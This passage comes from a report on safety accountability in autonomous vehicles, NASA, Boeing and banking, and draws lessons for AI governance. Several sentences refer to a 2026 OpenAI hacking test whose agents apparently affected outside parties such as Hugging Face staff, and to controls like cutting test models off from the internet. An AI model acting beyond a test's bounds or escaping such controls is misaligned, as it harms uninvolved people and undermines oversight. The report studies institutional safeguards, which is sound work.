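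Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet. Uber told the NTSB this was an operational decision that let it run more test cars. The operator sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had no colleague to notice if she picked up her phone.

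Each decision had a plausible reason, but it was nobody's main job at Uber to assess their combined effect, which was to leave the company relying almost entirely on one person's attention. Researchers have long found that people are bad at watching automation that rarely fails, and Uber had evidence of this from its own cars. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. It filmed the operators but seldom reviewed the recordings unless someone had reported a possible violation. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

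The NTSB attributes these choices to the company, not to particular executives. It investigates causes without assigning blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Readers can learn which safeguards Uber removed and why, but not whether the head of operations approved the move to one operator or whether anyone objected.

### The prosecution and the moral crumple zone

Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. The Maricopa County Attorney's Office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and sent the case back. The NTSB adopted its findings on Uber's safety management eight months later.

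Maricopa prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*). The judge accepted a plea agreement and gave her three years of supervised probation, according to The Independent.

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), published before any of those charges, opens with the crash to introduce a concept that seems to predict them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident she had limited power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

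One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for some of the cooling water, and the reading the operators used instead was misleading. Managers had also ignored persistent trouble with the filter that started the accident.

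Vasquez's case fits the concept only in part. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, she had good information available, because the streetlights were bright enough and nothing blocked her view, and her brakes worked. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly when the car had detected a pedestrian but neither stopped nor notified the driver. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Watching television was a serious failure, and it was fair to blame Vasquez for it.

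The concept fits the legal outcome much better. Vasquez did not choose to work alone, disable the factory braking or leave the camera recordings unwatched. By Thompson's standard, executives who had dismissed nine operators for using their phones should have known that another might do the same. The courts dealt with the last failure, and no executive had to answer for the earlier ones. An AI company could put an on-call engineer in a similar position by making her the last safeguard on a dangerous test and sending her alerts that are nearly always false.

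### Who knew at Cruise

Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors (GM) since 2016, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, so it had no operator to blame. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise said this happened because the car had mistaken a frontal collision for a side impact.

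The company briefed several regulators the next day. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had not told it about the dragging. Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and Cruise (2024) published the firm's report in a filing to another state regulator. It reconstructs the hours before and after the briefings:

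| Time on 3 October | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:14 a.m. | The full video became available, but Cruise's system did not notify anyone |
| 3:45 a.m. | Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, posted in a channel with 77 employees that the car had apparently moved with the pedestrian underneath |
| 6:00 a.m. | More than 100 people joined a crisis meeting, where staff discussed the dragging |
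| 6:25 a.m. | The chief operating officer, Gil West, messaged six senior leaders about it, including the chief executive, Kyle Vogt |
| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders discussed the dragging and chose not to correct Cruise's public statement |
| 10:30 a.m. | Six employees briefed the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, without mentioning the dragging |
| 11:30 a.m. | Cruise briefed the DMV, again without mentioning it |
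| 12:40 p.m. | Engineers showed senior leaders an analysis confirming it |

More than 100 employees therefore knew about it, or had been in meetings where colleagues discussed it, before Cruise briefed either regulator. At OpenAI in July 2026, and at NASA before the Challenger disaster, people in charge lacked a warning that others in the organisation had. At Cruise, the information reached the chief executive within nine hours of the accident, but nobody was responsible for making sure it also reached the regulators.

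### Why nobody told the regulators

Cruise's staff planned to play the video and answer questions, assuming the video would need no explanation. While preparing for the NHTSA meeting, Alicia Fenrick, a deputy general counsel, called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly". Her team drafted an answer in case NHTSA asked about it. But Wood's internet connection kept failing during the meeting, and he paused the video after the first impact to take questions and did not resume it. NHTSA had probably not seen the movement and didn't ask about it, and nobody from Cruise brought it up. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon.

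The DMV meeting went much the same way. Chief legal officer Jeff Bleich and head of government affairs David Estrada skipped the preparation but attended in person. Bleich said he had not known about the dragging at the time. In a later meeting with the city's transport agency, police and fire department, the video played properly and officials asked about the dragging. The DMV eventually learned of the dragging from another agency.

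Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports, which bad internet does not explain. A paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging drafted the first report for NHTSA, which requires a description of events after a crash as well as the crash itself. Cruise's rules required Fenrick and the communications director to approve the draft, but nobody discussed adding the dragging, which she had called the biggest issue that morning. The paralegal filed the second report without review, stating that there were no updates. Cruise disclosed the dragging only in the third report, a month after the accident, after GM pressed for it and Bleich ordered the change.

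Quinn Emanuel concluded that there was "no captain of the ship", meaning that no person or team had taken responsibility for telling regulators everything that mattered. Senior leaders missed important meetings, different employees attended different briefings, and nobody brought them together afterwards to compare what they had said. Cruise had a written plan for serious incidents, but one employee said that staff abandoned it because it was too laborious. Vogt and West disbanded the crisis team within a day.

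Cruise did have someone in charge of communication with the press. According to one interviewee, Vogt wanted to approve every video and media statement himself. Cruise's leaders concentrated on correcting early news reports that had wrongly blamed its car for the first collision. The company could evidently assign a task to a named person when its leaders thought the task important.

### The decision to keep the taxis running

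On the afternoon after the accident, Cruise's safety and engineering staff asked whether to take the taxis off the road until they had a fix. Vogt and West decided that the data did not justify doing so, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event. In this case, an outsider can tell who accepted the risk, what they knew and what reasons they gave.

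Their reasoning had some force, because keeping good driverless cars off the road could lead to more deaths. The NTSB told the US Senate that 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018, and it linked most of those deaths to human error. But Cruise's record was too short to show that its cars were good enough. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2018, or roughly 89 million miles for each death. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles in total, and about 0.06 deaths would be expected over that distance with human drivers. The record was more useful for judging minor collisions, but it provided almost no evidence of how often a car would drive on with someone trapped underneath.

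Cruise's taxis kept running in California until the DMV suspended the company's permits on 24 October. Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere later that week and recalled the software on 950 vehicles. The safety staff could raise the question of a pause, but they evidently could not order one.

### How far to trust Cruise's own review

Quinn Emanuel had unlimited access to Cruise's staff and records. It interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. But its clients were Cruise and GM, it interviewed no regulators, and it left it to engineers to assess the safety of the cars.

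These limits matter most for judging whether Cruise meant to mislead the DMV. The DMV says Cruise showed it only part of the video. One Cruise employee who attended agrees, but several others remember playing all of it. A search of Wood's computer did not settle it. Some employees had heard colleagues express relief that the DMV had not noticed the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise probably tried to play the full video and that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. It argued that Cruise would probably not have sent the video to NHTSA the same day if it had wanted to hide the dragging from the DMV.

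That argument is reasonable for the meetings but weaker for the written reports. The US Justice Department was already investigating when the review came out, as Fortune (2024) reported that January. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and accepted a $500,000 fine.

Quinn Emanuel also blamed managers who had mostly left by then. It wrote little about GM's oversight, beyond noting that Cruise largely operated independently. GM owned about 79% of Cruise. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, had become chair of Cruise's board in 2018, according to Fortune (2024).

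The review that Cruise paid for is more useful than the NTSB's independent one for tracing individual decisions, because the law firm that wrote it published names, times and internal messages. A public investigator with the same access would provide both independence and that level of detail.

AI companies should not assume that Cruise was unusually badly run. The blogger Dan Luu argues that the conduct the lawyers condemned is normal in technology companies, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large ones. This is his observation about the industry's culture, which matters here because many AI companies' managers come from it.

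### What the companies changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and restarted nine months later. It created a safety department separate from operations, hired experienced safety managers to run it, and moved operator training there. It also put a second person back in each car, left Volvo's braking on, and installed cameras that alert both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away. Any employee could now report a concern and request a suspension of testing, though this is weaker than a veto.

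The NTSB wrote that these changes began to address the problems. The best evidence that any of them worked comes from Uber's simulation of the crash with newer software, in which the car braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and did not hit Herzberg. The changes in authority are much harder to judge, because by then Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph, compared with up to 45 mph in earlier tests. Uber expected to finish its new safety management system in about 2024, but in December 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving division to a rival, Aurora.

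Vogt resigned in November 2023. By the time Cruise published the review, 11 employees involved directly or indirectly in the briefings had left, and the company had announced it would cut 24% of its staff. Quinn Emanuel recommended that Cruise set up a small team, reporting to the chief executive, to deal with regulators, and a crisis team with one person in charge. It also recommended that a lawyer and either a safety officer or a senior engineer approve every accident report.

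Requiring more approvals might not have been enough, since two people had already approved the first misleading report. The engineer's approval would help more if the engineer also had to check the report against the car's data. In December 2024, before Cruise had restarted its driverless service, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing the cost and growing competition. Neither Uber nor Cruise therefore used its new arrangements under the conditions in which the old ones had failed.

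## Engineers with independent authority at NASA and Boeing

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. By midnight their managers had withdrawn the advice. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. After losing a second shuttle in 2003, NASA gave some of its engineers and safety specialists the right to refuse an exception to a safety requirement, which Thiokol's engineers had lacked. Some Boeing employees held a similar power on behalf of the US aviation regulator, but Boeing paid them and managed their careers.

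### The night before the Challenger launch

The engineers were worried about the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of the boosters. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. The coldest seals on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and more soot had leaked past the first seal on that flight than on any other. Cold rubber is stiff and slow to close a gap. The engineer Roger Boisjoly compared using it as a seal to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

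The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger accident, reconstructed the evening from testimony. At 8:45 p.m. Thiokol's staff in Utah joined a conference call with NASA officials in Florida and at the Marshall centre in Alabama, which managed the boosters. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching with seals colder than 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project for Marshall, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and that the rule might keep the shuttle from flying until April.

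Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer and took about 30. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through their evidence again and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. According to Boisjoly, a senior vice-president, Jerald Mason, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers made the decision among themselves, and Thiokol told NASA to go ahead. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke.

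Hardy's promise had in effect given Thiokol a veto, and Thiokol's managers gave it up within two hours. The commission concluded that they did so at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Mason testified that Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him. But a company that depends on a customer for future contracts is badly placed to veto that customer's plans.

The burden of proof also changed that evening. Thiokol normally had to show that its rockets were ready to fly, but this time, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He did not notice the change until days later. Boisjoly had no figures for how much the cold mattered, and soot had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that the engineers could never have proved that the seals would fail, because five of them held even on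 the day of the accident.

Mulloy's side also had weak evidence. He argued that the shuttle had flown successfully 24 times under the existing rules. If the chance of losing a shuttle had been 1 in 25 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been 0.96²⁴, or about 38%. So nobody could tell from this record whether the shuttle was safe or very dangerous, and none of those flights had launched in such cold.

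### Why senior officials did not know

NASA approved launches in four steps. Contractors certified their parts in writing at Level IV. Project managers such as Mulloy and Reinartz reviewed them at Level III, as did Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, at Level II. Jesse Moore, the associate administrator for space flight, decided at Level I. Marshall's deputy shuttle manager had suggested that evening that Reinartz alert Aldrich. Reinartz confirmed to the commission that he had chosen not to take the dispute to Level II.

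At about 11:30 p.m., Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich to tell him that storms had driven back the booster recovery ships and that NASA might lose some parachutes. They did not mention the seals, whose failure could endanger the crew. Mulloy explained that they reported the weather at sea because it was outside a written launch limit. He said no limit existed for the temperature of the joints, so he regarded the seals as a Level III matter that his level had resolved.

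In July 1985, Mulloy had also restricted launches because of seal damage, but he then waived the restriction for six flights in a row. Neither Moore nor Aldrich knew of the restriction or the waivers. Moore, Aldrich, the launch director and the head of the Kennedy Space Center all testified that they had not heard of Thiokol's objections before the launch. The launch director said he would have stopped it if he had. He said this in hindsight, but he had no chance to consider the objections at the time.

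### Normalization of deviance

In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation of how NASA got into this position, which she called the normalization of deviance. Engineers found damage that the design did not allow for, analysed it, and judged that enough margin remained, and the shuttle flew again. When it came back safely, they came to expect the damage, and slightly worse damage the next time seemed like a small step. On her account, nobody had to break a rule or knowingly gamble with lives.

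Some of the commission's evidence fits this well. Thiokol had tested seals with large pieces cut out and found that they still held, which made ordinary erosion look harmless. The booster project eventually stopped classifying erosion as an anomaly. NASA required projects to log anomalies and report them upwards, so reclassifying erosion also removed it from the reports Aldrich received.

Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, objected that Vaughan had replaced power with culture in her explanation. On the evening before the launch, the engineers thought launching at 26°F was dangerous, not normal. They said so, and people with more authority overrode them. Vaughan's account also makes it hard to say who should have acted differently, because it has everyone following the culture. Thompson found the same weakness in "many hands" explanations generally. But Mulloy and Reinartz each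 made choices that someone else in the same post might not have made. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, treats the Rogers Commission's emphasis on poor communication at Marshall as one interpretation that has dominated the discussion.

Vaughan seems to be right about the years before the launch, and Perrow about the night of the decision. Their explanations call for different remedies. The gradual drift that Vaughan describes calls for someone who took no part in it to hold people to the original limit. The problem Perrow describes, that managers can overrule their staff, calls for someone those managers cannot overrule.

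### Columbia

Seventeen years later, NASA repeated much of the pattern. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers wanted pictures from military satellites or telescopes to see how badly the wing was damaged. The investigators counted three requests for images and at least eight "missed opportunities" to discover the damage, according to an extract from their report published by Spaceflight Now. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

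Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, cancelled the request to the Defense Department for pictures of the shuttle. She had asked colleagues whether anybody had a formal requirement for the pictures, but had not reached the engineers studying the damage. As in 1986, those engineers found that they had to show the shuttle was unsafe, which they could not do without the pictures. Furniss reported at the time that Hal Gehman, who chaired the investigation, told Congress that NASA's bureaucracy had also prevented it from accepting a government mapping agency's offer of images. Nobody knows whether pictures would have saved the crew.

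Ham was responsible for the mission's progress as well as its safety, and so had Mulloy been before her. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) therefore recommended an independent authority that would be responsible for technical requirements "and all waivers to them", but not for schedule or cost. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, in a report by the aviation journalist Warwick. The board did not trust NASA to stay careful just because it remembered a recent accident, so it also required the agency to have a detailed plan for the new authority before the shuttle flew again.

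### How NASA's technical authority works

NASA responded with what it calls technical authority, which its *Technical Authority FAQs* divides into three kinds: engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medical. NASA applied it to all its space flight programmes, not just the shuttle. The people who hold this authority report through their own line to the chief engineer, the chief of safety or the chief medical officer. Their funding does not come from the project they review, so a project manager who dislikes their judgement can't cut their budget.

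Suppose that a project wants to fly with a valve that it has tested only down to 40°F, although the requirement is 20°F. The decision goes through these steps:

1. The project asks for a waiver and explains why the valve is safe enough.
2. The technical authority judges the case on its technical merits. Under NASA's *NPD 8700.1E*, an earlier version of its safety policy, the authority must approve the decision if it owns the requirement, and must concur with it if somebody else does.
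3. If people will be exposed to the remaining risk, they have to consent. For a spacecraft, this means the astronauts, usually through the managers who represent them.
4. The programme manager formally accepts the risk, so that a named person has taken it on.
5. Anyone who still disagrees can lodge a formal dissent, and managers at a higher level must review it.

The technical authority can block a decision to fly, but the manager who wants to fly accepts the risk and must sign for it. This keeps responsibility with the person who benefits from going ahead, who can't later claim that the safety staff made the choice. The astronauts' consent adds a check by people who have good reason to read the analysis carefully, because their lives are at risk.

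Formal dissent would have changed the Challenger call most directly. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* defines it as a disagreement that a person considers important enough for higher management to decide and specifically asks to have recorded. Boisjoly said he had had his say and respected management's right to decide. Under the later rule, he could have insisted that somebody above Reinartz hear the argument, though he would still have had to do it that night, in front of his employers and their biggest customer.

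In 2020 NASA changed the name "dissenting opinion" to "formal dissent". NASA explained in a memo that the old name implied that a dissent could rest on something other than data. Expecting dissents to rest on data makes them easier to judge, but it would be a mistake to apply that standard strictly. Boisjoly had been asking for tests of the cold rubber since October and still had almost no data. Not knowing what will happen in conditions outside past experience has to count as a sufficient reason to dissent.

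The separation is also incomplete. NASA's *Technical Authority Process*, training material from 2008, shows that an engineer with delegated authority could also serve as the project's systems engineering manager, provided that nobody assessed their own work. In some of these cases the project manager had to agree to the appointment. Engineers inside a project know it far better than outsiders do, but they also share its deadlines. Both lines of command end at NASA's administrator, who has to answer to Congress for delays. In 2017 the agency began checking whether the arrangement still met the Columbia board's intent, and NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) lists funding among the things it examined.

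### Starliner

The hardest test of the reform came in June 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and for a time the crew could not fully control the capsule. They recovered four of the thrusters and docked. NASA and Boeing then spent more than two months deciding whether the astronauts could come home in it. On 24 August NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX capsule the following March.

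At first, the post-Columbia rules seemed to have worked in this case. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), by the outside experts who advise NASA and Congress, concluded that technical authorities had had "an appropriate voice" and that NASA had demanded proof that the return was safe. Another thruster failed as the empty capsule came down, and NASA's later investigation found that one more failure on the same axis would have killed any crew aboard.

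That investigation, released in February 2026, was much harsher. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) quotes it at length. The investigators drew on 66 interviews with people ranging from senior managers to line engineers. Some interviewees felt that NASA had to show Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. One compared arguing the opposing view to "pushing a rock uphill". Others described yelling in meetings. According to Michigan Public (2026), NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told reporters that the most troubling failure was one of decision-making and leadership, not hardware.

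Both descriptions can be partly true. The panel watched meetings as they happened, when people knew that outsiders were present, while the investigators asked participants about them in private a year later. A technical authority can have a seat, a turn to speak and a formal right to refuse, and still find them miserable to use. But the contradiction about the burden of proof is serious, because reversing that burden contributed to both shuttle disasters. Managers also described the mood quite differently in public. In September 2024 Steve Stich, who ran NASA's commercial crew programme, said of the debates that he "wouldn't say it was a yelling screaming kind of meeting" (*Whither Starliner?*, The Space Review, 2024).

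The same article shows a gap in the dissent process. Ten days before the decision, officials said nobody had filed a formal dissent because there was no decision yet to dissent from. For two months, engineers who thought the return too dangerous could argue against it, but the formal process did not start, and by the time NASA decided, everyone agreed.

The worst failures in decision-making came before launch. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's earlier uncrewed test flights, and tests had shown that they might get hotter than their design allowed. NASA accepted the risk without resolving the problem, which investigators described as "effectively mischaracterizing the severity" of it. The safety panel could not work out how anyone had decided to waive a requirement for backup thrusters on the crew module, apparently without supporting data. This waiver is the clearest evidence that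 the reform had weakened, because control over waivers was central to the Columbia board's recommendation.

The investigators blamed the contract for part of this. NASA was buying a transport service at a fixed price and had deliberately limited its involvement in the design, so its engineers did not know the capsule well enough to certify it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, NASA kept formal authority over crew safety, while much of the real authority went to Boeing, which had the information. NASA also badly wanted two companies that could carry crews. And for 41 of the 60 months before the flight, the planned launch date was less than six months away.

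It was also unclear who was in charge. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) lists overlapping roles among the crew programme, the space station programme and Boeing. NASA could have resolved this by declaring a mishap or a "high-visibility close call", which under its rules would have made its safety office responsible for the investigation. It had done so after Starliner's first, uncrewed test flight, but did not in 2024. In its next annual report, the safety panel called this "a diffusion of safety accountability" and recommended that NASA make such declarations mandatory (SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*).

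So the reform partly lasted. NASA launched two astronauts in Boeing's Starliner capsule without understanding it well enough, but then declined to bring them home in it. That refusal, in August 2024, was unusually easy because the crew were safe on the station, another company's capsule could fetch them, and Starliner had already met the test objectives that needed people on board. Refusing to launch would have further delayed a programme that was already years late, and nobody had insisted on doing so.

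The panel's latest report lists four things that technical authority needs: independence from cost and schedule, the same standards in every programme, enough resources, and leaders who support it (Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026)). The resources are in doubt, because the panel expected NASA's workforce to fall to about 15,000 by the end of 2026, the smallest since 1960, and experienced engineers were among those leaving.

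### Boeing's delegated certification

Boeing's 737 MAX shows the risk of having independent engineers work for the company whose product they approve. Two of the planes crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

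The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that a new aircraft meets safety rules, but it has never had enough engineers to check everything itself. US law lets it delegate much of the work to employees of the manufacturer. At Boeing, about 1,500 people worked in the unit that did this, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them. When one of these employees found that a part complied with the rules, the finding counted as the FAA's. The employees had to exercise independent judgement for the FAA, but Boeing paid them, reviewed their performance and could promote them.

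In September 2020, after an 18-month investigation, the House Transportation Committee reported that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and had judged the result catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. It also found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts after Boeing objected. An outside regulator can therefore have the same weakness as an internal one.

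The committee obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the employees with delegated authority who answered, 39% said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey does not show how many gave in to the pressure, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. Still, Boeing knew two years before the first crash that many respondents felt pressured in a job that depended on their independence.

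| | Thiokol's engineers in 1986 | NASA's technical authorities | Boeing's delegated employees before 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid them | The contractor | NASA, from outside the project's budget | The manufacturer |
| What they could do | Advise | Refuse a waiver or refuse to concur with a risk | Approve a design for the regulator, or decline to |
| Who could put pressure on them | Their managers and NASA | Senior NASA leaders | Their managers |

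Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law still lets the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers' employees, but it tried to protect those employees. The FAA must now approve each person a large manufacturer appoints to this role and assign FAA advisers they can talk to directly. The law also prohibits supervisors from harassing or obstructing them, and it requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS.

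An expert panel required by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit so that managers had fewer chances to interfere, but that they could still retaliate, particularly through pay and the ranking of staff for layoffs. In October 2024 the Transportation Department's inspector general judged the FAA's oversight of Boeing's factories ineffective. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations around the time a fuselage panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. It alleged that in one case a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the delegated unit to approve an aircraft the member had found non-compliant, so that Boeing could deliver it on time.

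That case is evidence that the protections help but are still far from fully effective. Someone at Boeing applied the pressure about three years after Congress had outlawed it. But the reviewer's finding was on record, and a regulator with the power to punish the company learned of it.

### What an AI company could copy

An AI company could adopt the central idea of technical authority without waiting for a law, by moving ownership of its most important safety limits, and of every exception to them, out of the teams with deadlines. For example, if a rule said that models in hacking tests must have no route to the internet, a research team that wanted to relax it for a week would need a signature from an engineer whose budget and promotion do not depend on research. The research head would then have to accept the remaining risk in writing. The European code's standard arrangement also separates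 risk monitoring from product work, but it gives the monitoring executive no right to refuse.

The company could also require an independent signature before anyone restarts a test after an incident. At OpenAI on 7 July 2026, that would have forced somebody outside the research team to ask what the agents had been doing. The company could give staff a right of formal dissent and avoid the gap in NASA's process by letting them use it against an activity that is already under way, as OpenAI's test was on 27 June.

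NASA's step-by-step reviews are harder to transfer to AI because they depend on infrequent, separate launches. The shuttle flew 135 times in 30 years, and everyone knew when the next decision was due. A large AI developer may start thousands of training and test runs in a week. Requiring four levels of review for each would either stop the work or lead people to sign without reading. The company would have to set limits in advance, let runs within them proceed without review, and require signatures only for exceptions, major releases and restarts. Those limits would need to cover the serious dangers, because people can discount a danger that has no written limit, as Mulloy did the night before the Challenger launch.

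AI developers cannot get consent from the people at risk as NASA can from astronauts, who are few, expert and present, and can refuse to board. The people a model might harm are strangers, like the staff of Hugging Face, who could not have agreed to a test they had never heard of. A board committee could try to represent them, but only a public authority has a clear mandate to do so.

Protection against retaliation also depends heavily on outsiders. A company can promise not to punish an engineer who blocks a launch, but its executives can change their minds. The FAA can approve appointments, hear from reviewers directly and fine the company for pressuring them, although some pressure continued despite these powers. An AI company that appoints independent reviewers without similar outside backing would be more like Boeing before 2020 than like NASA.

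Refusing a release is in one respect easier for an AI company, because customers can usually keep using the old model. NASA's engineers prevailed in 2024 partly because another spacecraft was available.

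## Named executives and risk officers in banks

Banking offers better statistics on decision authority than single cases such as the Challenger launch or the certification of the 737 MAX, which nobody can rerun with a different person in charge. There are many banks, the listed ones disclose who manages their risks, and their share prices reflect their losses daily. Since 2016, the UK has also required banks to assign each important duty to a named executive, and Australia, Hong Kong and Singapore have adopted similar rules.

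### The UK's regime for senior managers

The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped blame for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. It wanted individuals to be answerable, because it believed that otherwise no one would be. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016, insurers since December 2018 and most other financial firms since December 2019.

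Two regulators run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms behave. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes the main requirements:

- Every senior manager has a **statement of responsibilities**. Some duties come with the post, so the head of finance answers for the bank's financial resources. The bank must assign others, such as whistleblowing and outsourcing, to one or more senior managers.
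- The bank keeps a **responsibilities map**, a single document showing how it is run and who holds which duty. This should make it easier to spot a duty that nobody holds.
- Senior managers must take **reasonable steps** to control the part of the business they run and make it comply with the rules. They must also take care over what they delegate.

The last requirement limits the other two. A manager whose department fails has not broken the rule if she took reasonable steps, so a regulator has to look at what she did as well as which post she held. This avoids making the person at the top answer for everything, which Thompson warned against.

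A regulator must approve senior managers before they start. In the year to September 2020 the PRA received 1,360 applications and approved 1,146, and firms withdrew 98. It had never formally rejected anyone, but firms can withdraw an application before the decision, and some may have done so because they expected a rejection. The bank itself checks every year that the next tier of staff, whose work can also do serious damage, are fit for their jobs. This annual check is the "certification" in the regime's name.

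### The fine on TSB's chief information officer

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and wanted it to move to a version of Sabadell's platform. SABIS, Sabadell's IT subsidiary, would build and run the new version.

TSB moved its data on the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and all 550 branches had problems. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve it.

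Carlos Abarca was TSB's chief information officer. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), his statement of responsibilities covered the bank's IT and the design and management of the migration. He was also responsible for the bank's relationship with its supplier, SABIS, and TSB's risk register named him as owner of the risk that the migration would make its systems unstable. He had been chief executive of SABIS in Spain until he joined TSB in October 2015, so he knew the company well but also had more reason than most to trust it.

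SABIS depended on 85 other companies. In October 2017, TSB's board received a warning, in the chief risk officer's monthly report, that the bank still did not understand the risks in this chain. TSB had by then moved a few services early, including its mobile app and cash machines, and each of these moves had run into problems. Abarca did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS could cope with the rest. He relied instead on assurances that arrived in the last three weeks:

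| April 2018 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4–5 April | SABIS asked its four critical suppliers to confirm that they were ready, and three did |
| 5 April | SABIS wrote to Abarca that it was confident, although some tests remained |
| 10 April | The fourth supplier replied; TSB's board met to decide whether to give up its fallback, a copy of Lloyds' system |
| 17 April | SABIS's remaining tests ended; Abarca signed a statement for the board that SABIS was ready |
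| 18 April | The board received a 972-page memo recommending the migration |
| 20–22 April | TSB migrated, with practically no way back |

The PRA found that the letters partly described what the companies expected to do, and that all but one mentioned unfinished tasks or tests. Abarca did not ask for updated letters or check whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' claims. He gave SABIS's readiness one paragraph in his statement, which ended "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board's papers did not include SABIS's letter, so the directors relied on Abarca's view of it, and the letter itself relied on what the suppliers had said.

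The PRA concluded that he had not taken reasonable steps to supervise SABIS. It set the penalty at 15% of his £777,357 income for the tax year before the breach ended, or £116,600. A 30% discount for settling early reduced this to £81,620, about five and a half weeks' pay. The PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless, and he had earlier been instrumental in postponing the migration from November 2017. The PRA fined TSB itself £18.9 million in its *Final Notice* (2022) to the bank.

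Because of the regime, outsiders can trace the failure to the person who held the duty, and can read what he knew, what he told the board and what happened to him. The public has none of this information about whoever restarted OpenAI's hacking tests on 7 July 2026.

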